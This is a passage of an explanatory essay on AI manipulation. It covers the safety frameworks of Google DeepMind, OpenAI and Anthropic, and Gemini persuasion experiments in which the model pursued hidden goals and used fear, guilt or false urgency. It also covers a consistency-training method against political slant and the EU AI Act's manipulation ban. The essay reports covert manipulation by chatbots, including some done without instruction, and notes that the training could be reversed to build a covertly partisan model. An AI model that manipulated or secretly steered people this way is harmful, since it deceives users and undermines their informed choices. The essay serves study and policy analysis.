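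The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, keeps the level but still labels it exploratory. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. Both companies therefore seem to treat the speed of harm as important. OpenAI considers it when deciding whether to track a risk at all, while Google DeepMind tracks manipulation but recommends less security because the harm is slow.

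Google DeepMind may also judge a release acceptable partly because other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. This reasoning about uplift is sound, but if every company follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

Anthropic included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet a new California law and other requirements. It also has a separate voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July. All three companies now name manipulation as a serious risk. Legal pressure probably explains much of this agreement, because OpenAI and Anthropic both named it in compliance documents, and the European Union's code of practice for advanced models lists the same four risks as OpenAI's framework.

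The companies' rules for customers differ more. OpenAI restricts political campaigning even when it is honest. Anthropic used to ban campaign and lobbying content broadly, but in September 2025 it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Google forbids customers to pass off generated content as human work in order to deceive. A ban on campaigning is easier to apply because a reviewer only has to recognise a campaign leaflet, but it also stops honest candidates from getting help with one. A ban on deception allows that help but requires the reviewer to judge whether the leaflet is misleading.

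### Testing a model for manipulation

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed tests. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study in which 610 people in Britain either talked with a chatbot or read flashcards of common arguments. The researchers told the chatbot to persuade people and gave it manipulative techniques it could use. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but no more than its predecessor, and it stayed well below the level that would have triggered a closer review.

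*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, investments and health supplements. One group read cards that favoured one side. The other two groups had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards the riskier of two funds. For one of these groups, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. For the other, they named no techniques and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

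Participants then made choices that seemed to have real consequences. For instance, they could sign a petition, give up part of their bonus to support a cause, invest it or try a supplement. The researchers had invented the organisations, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

| Subject | Gemini compared with the cards | Effect of telling Gemini to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
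| Public policy | Changed more beliefs and got more people to sign petitions | No detectable difference |
| Investments | Changed more beliefs and got more people to stake their bonus | Strengthened existing beliefs more often |
| Health | Reversed more beliefs, but only when told to manipulate | Reversed beliefs more often |

In the health study, Gemini without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. This may be because the cards were unusually persuasive. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, whereas the investment cards looked like analysts' opinions.

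Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. So a company cannot assume that a chatbot will avoid these techniques just because nobody told it to use them. But using more of them did not reliably make Gemini more persuasive. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while disparaging outsiders was associated with more change in belief. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

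The main weakness of the design is the comparison with cards, because a chatbot might do better than a card by answering questions, which is not manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy". A better comparison would be a chatbot that states its aim openly and argues only with relevant facts. The results also differed between India and the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in Britain alone, like the one in 2025, may be a poor guide to the risk elsewhere. The experiments covered only people talking to Gemini directly, and did not test how much Gemini would help a propagandist write posts for fake accounts.

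xAI uses a much simpler test. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), one model has 15 turns to trick another into saying a codeword, without using the word itself or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the games, and the company concluded that the model's persuasive abilities posed no significant risk. That conclusion is hard to justify. The earlier Grok 4 won only 13% of its games, yet it was one of the three models that promoted conspiracy theories to people in the experiment by Costello and colleagues.

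### Training models to treat both sides alike

A company could also train a model not to favour one side. In May 2026, Phan, Kim and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They were concerned about covert bias, which a reader may not notice without comparing answers to similar requests. For example, when they asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it wrote a long critique of the religion. When they made the same request about Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and mostly criticised particular laws and movements.

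They therefore tested models on 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, asking for arguments for and against each. Another language model scored the answers on two measures. "Sentiment consistency" measures whether the two answers in a pair have similar framing and tone. "Helpfulness consistency" measures whether the model gives substantial answers instead of refusing or hedging. A model needs to do well on both, because it could look balanced by being equally evasive on every subject, or look helpful by adopting whatever slant the user requests.

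The training has a separate reward for each goal. For sentiment, the researchers first generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic. A judge placed the model's own answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the reward was highest at 3. They then multiplied the two parts of the score:

reward = reward for balance × reward for helpfulness

An evasive answer therefore earned little or nothing, however balanced it was.

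The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. Its sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models they tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. On a separate test of whether models treat opposing political requests equally, Qwen's score rose from 82% to 98% after training. The researchers used different judge models for training and the main evaluation, which makes it less likely that the gains came only from fitting one judge's scoring.

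The study had no human readers, so it doesn't show that the trained model influences people's politics any less. The topics come from American and Western politics, and each test was a single question and answer. Phan and colleagues also warn that the model will reproduce any slant in the sample answers that define the midpoint.

Consistency training addresses a model's own slant but does not address users who want propaganda. It may make the model more useful to them, since the trained model is more willing to argue for either side on request. A developer could also use almost the same procedure to train a covertly partisan model by giving the highest reward to answers scored 1 or 5 instead of 3.

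A company also cannot impose such training on people who run an open model themselves. They can write their own instructions, decline to install the balanced version or train the balance away. One reason Google DeepMind gives for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is that anyone who has them may be able to remove its safeguards. Phan and colleagues cite research by David Rozado in which light additional training was enough to move models to arbitrary positions on the political spectrum. People who run open models could also use persuasion training to make a small model more effective, and only a law can forbid them to use the result for manipulation.

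### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It covers anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the way it describes, and the Act's exemption for open-source software does not extend to it. A practice is illegal only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
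2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
3. This causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The preamble says that the harm does not have to be intended. It describes significant harm mainly as harm to people's physical or psychological health or their finances, and it says that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative.

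The fourth condition makes the ban much narrower than most philosophical accounts of manipulation. Susser and colleagues would count the friends who covertly steered a martini lover away from a night of drinking as manipulators, even though they did no harm. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative attempts as harmful even when they fail, partly because a company can observe a model's behaviour before release but can't yet know its consequences.

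The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban in February 2025 that describe where lawful persuasion ends. An AI system may appeal to emotion as well as reason if it is open about its aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people free to evaluate that information. Manipulation typically works covertly or exploits people's weaknesses, so that they can't make a free and informed choice. El-Sayed and colleagues draw a similar distinction, but they do not require the persuader to announce a goal.

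Since August 2025, companies that break the ban have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities are responsible for enforcing the ban, but many countries missed the August deadline for appointing them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems. The proposal did not change the ban on manipulation.

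### Three chatbots under the ban

An openly labelled chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories is almost certainly legal. It doesn't meet the first condition, because people know what it is and can check its evidence. An occasional mistake, such as Gemini's claim that Charlie Kirk had not been murdered, is probably not a deceptive "technique". If the operator told the chatbot to invent evidence, as in the first two of the 2026 experiments, it could meet the first three conditions, but giving up a belief in chemtrails is unlikely to count as significant harm.

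A charity chatbot that pretends to be human is deceptive, but for the ban to apply, a regulator would also have to show that donors would not have given if they had known the truth. Harm would be harder to prove, because someone who gives a pound to a real charity has lost very little. The ban therefore probably doesn't apply, but Article 50 of the Act does. Since August 2026, it has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. If the charity were fake and the chatbot took someone's savings, the ban would very likely apply, as would ordinary fraud law.

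The ban is weakest against covert political persuasion, one of the main things people fear from persuasive AI. Suppose a company secretly instructed its chatbot to promote universal basic income. Hiding the purpose could well count as manipulative. But when Velez and colleagues gave a chatbot the same instruction, with their participants' consent, the effect on votes was so small that a regulator would struggle to show that the company's chatbot had changed anyone's decision. The regulator would also have to explain how voting for basic income harms someone, which would be hard to do without taking a side on the policy. The EU's separate rules on political advertising, which require labels and the name of the sponsor, may fit better if someone has paid for the messages.

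### Political speech

Civil libertarians have good reason to worry about laws against political manipulation. Politicians exaggerate, appeal to fear and leave out inconvenient facts, so a government that could punish "manipulative" campaigning would be tempted to use that power against its opponents first. Even an impartial regulator might scare small campaigns away from useful tools. Such laws would also face constitutional obstacles in the United States. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, partly because it did not want the government to decide which false statements to punish.

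Supporters of regulation can reply that a law can forbid people to conceal that a machine is speaking, or who is paying for it, and apply equally to every party. Officials can check whether a chatbot claimed to be human without judging its arguments. California has had such a law since 2019. It prohibits people from using a bot that hides its artificial identity in order to deceive someone into buying something or voting a certain way.

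This reply is strongest for concealment. A rule against deceptive content still requires someone to decide what is true, and it would miss paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. But rules against concealment can also do harm if they make sponsors reveal their names. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman's right to hand out anonymous leaflets about a school tax, because people with unpopular opinions may have reason to fear retaliation if they are identified. A rule that only requires chatbots to be identified as chatbots is easier to defend because it doesn't expose anyone.

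A disclosure requirement would protect people less than its supporters might hope, since the AI in the conspiracy experiments still persuaded people who had been told its aim. But disclosure lets people decide whom to listen to. It would have stopped the Reddit accounts from posing as a trauma counsellor and a rape victim, and an honest campaign could comply by adding one sentence to its chatbot's greeting.
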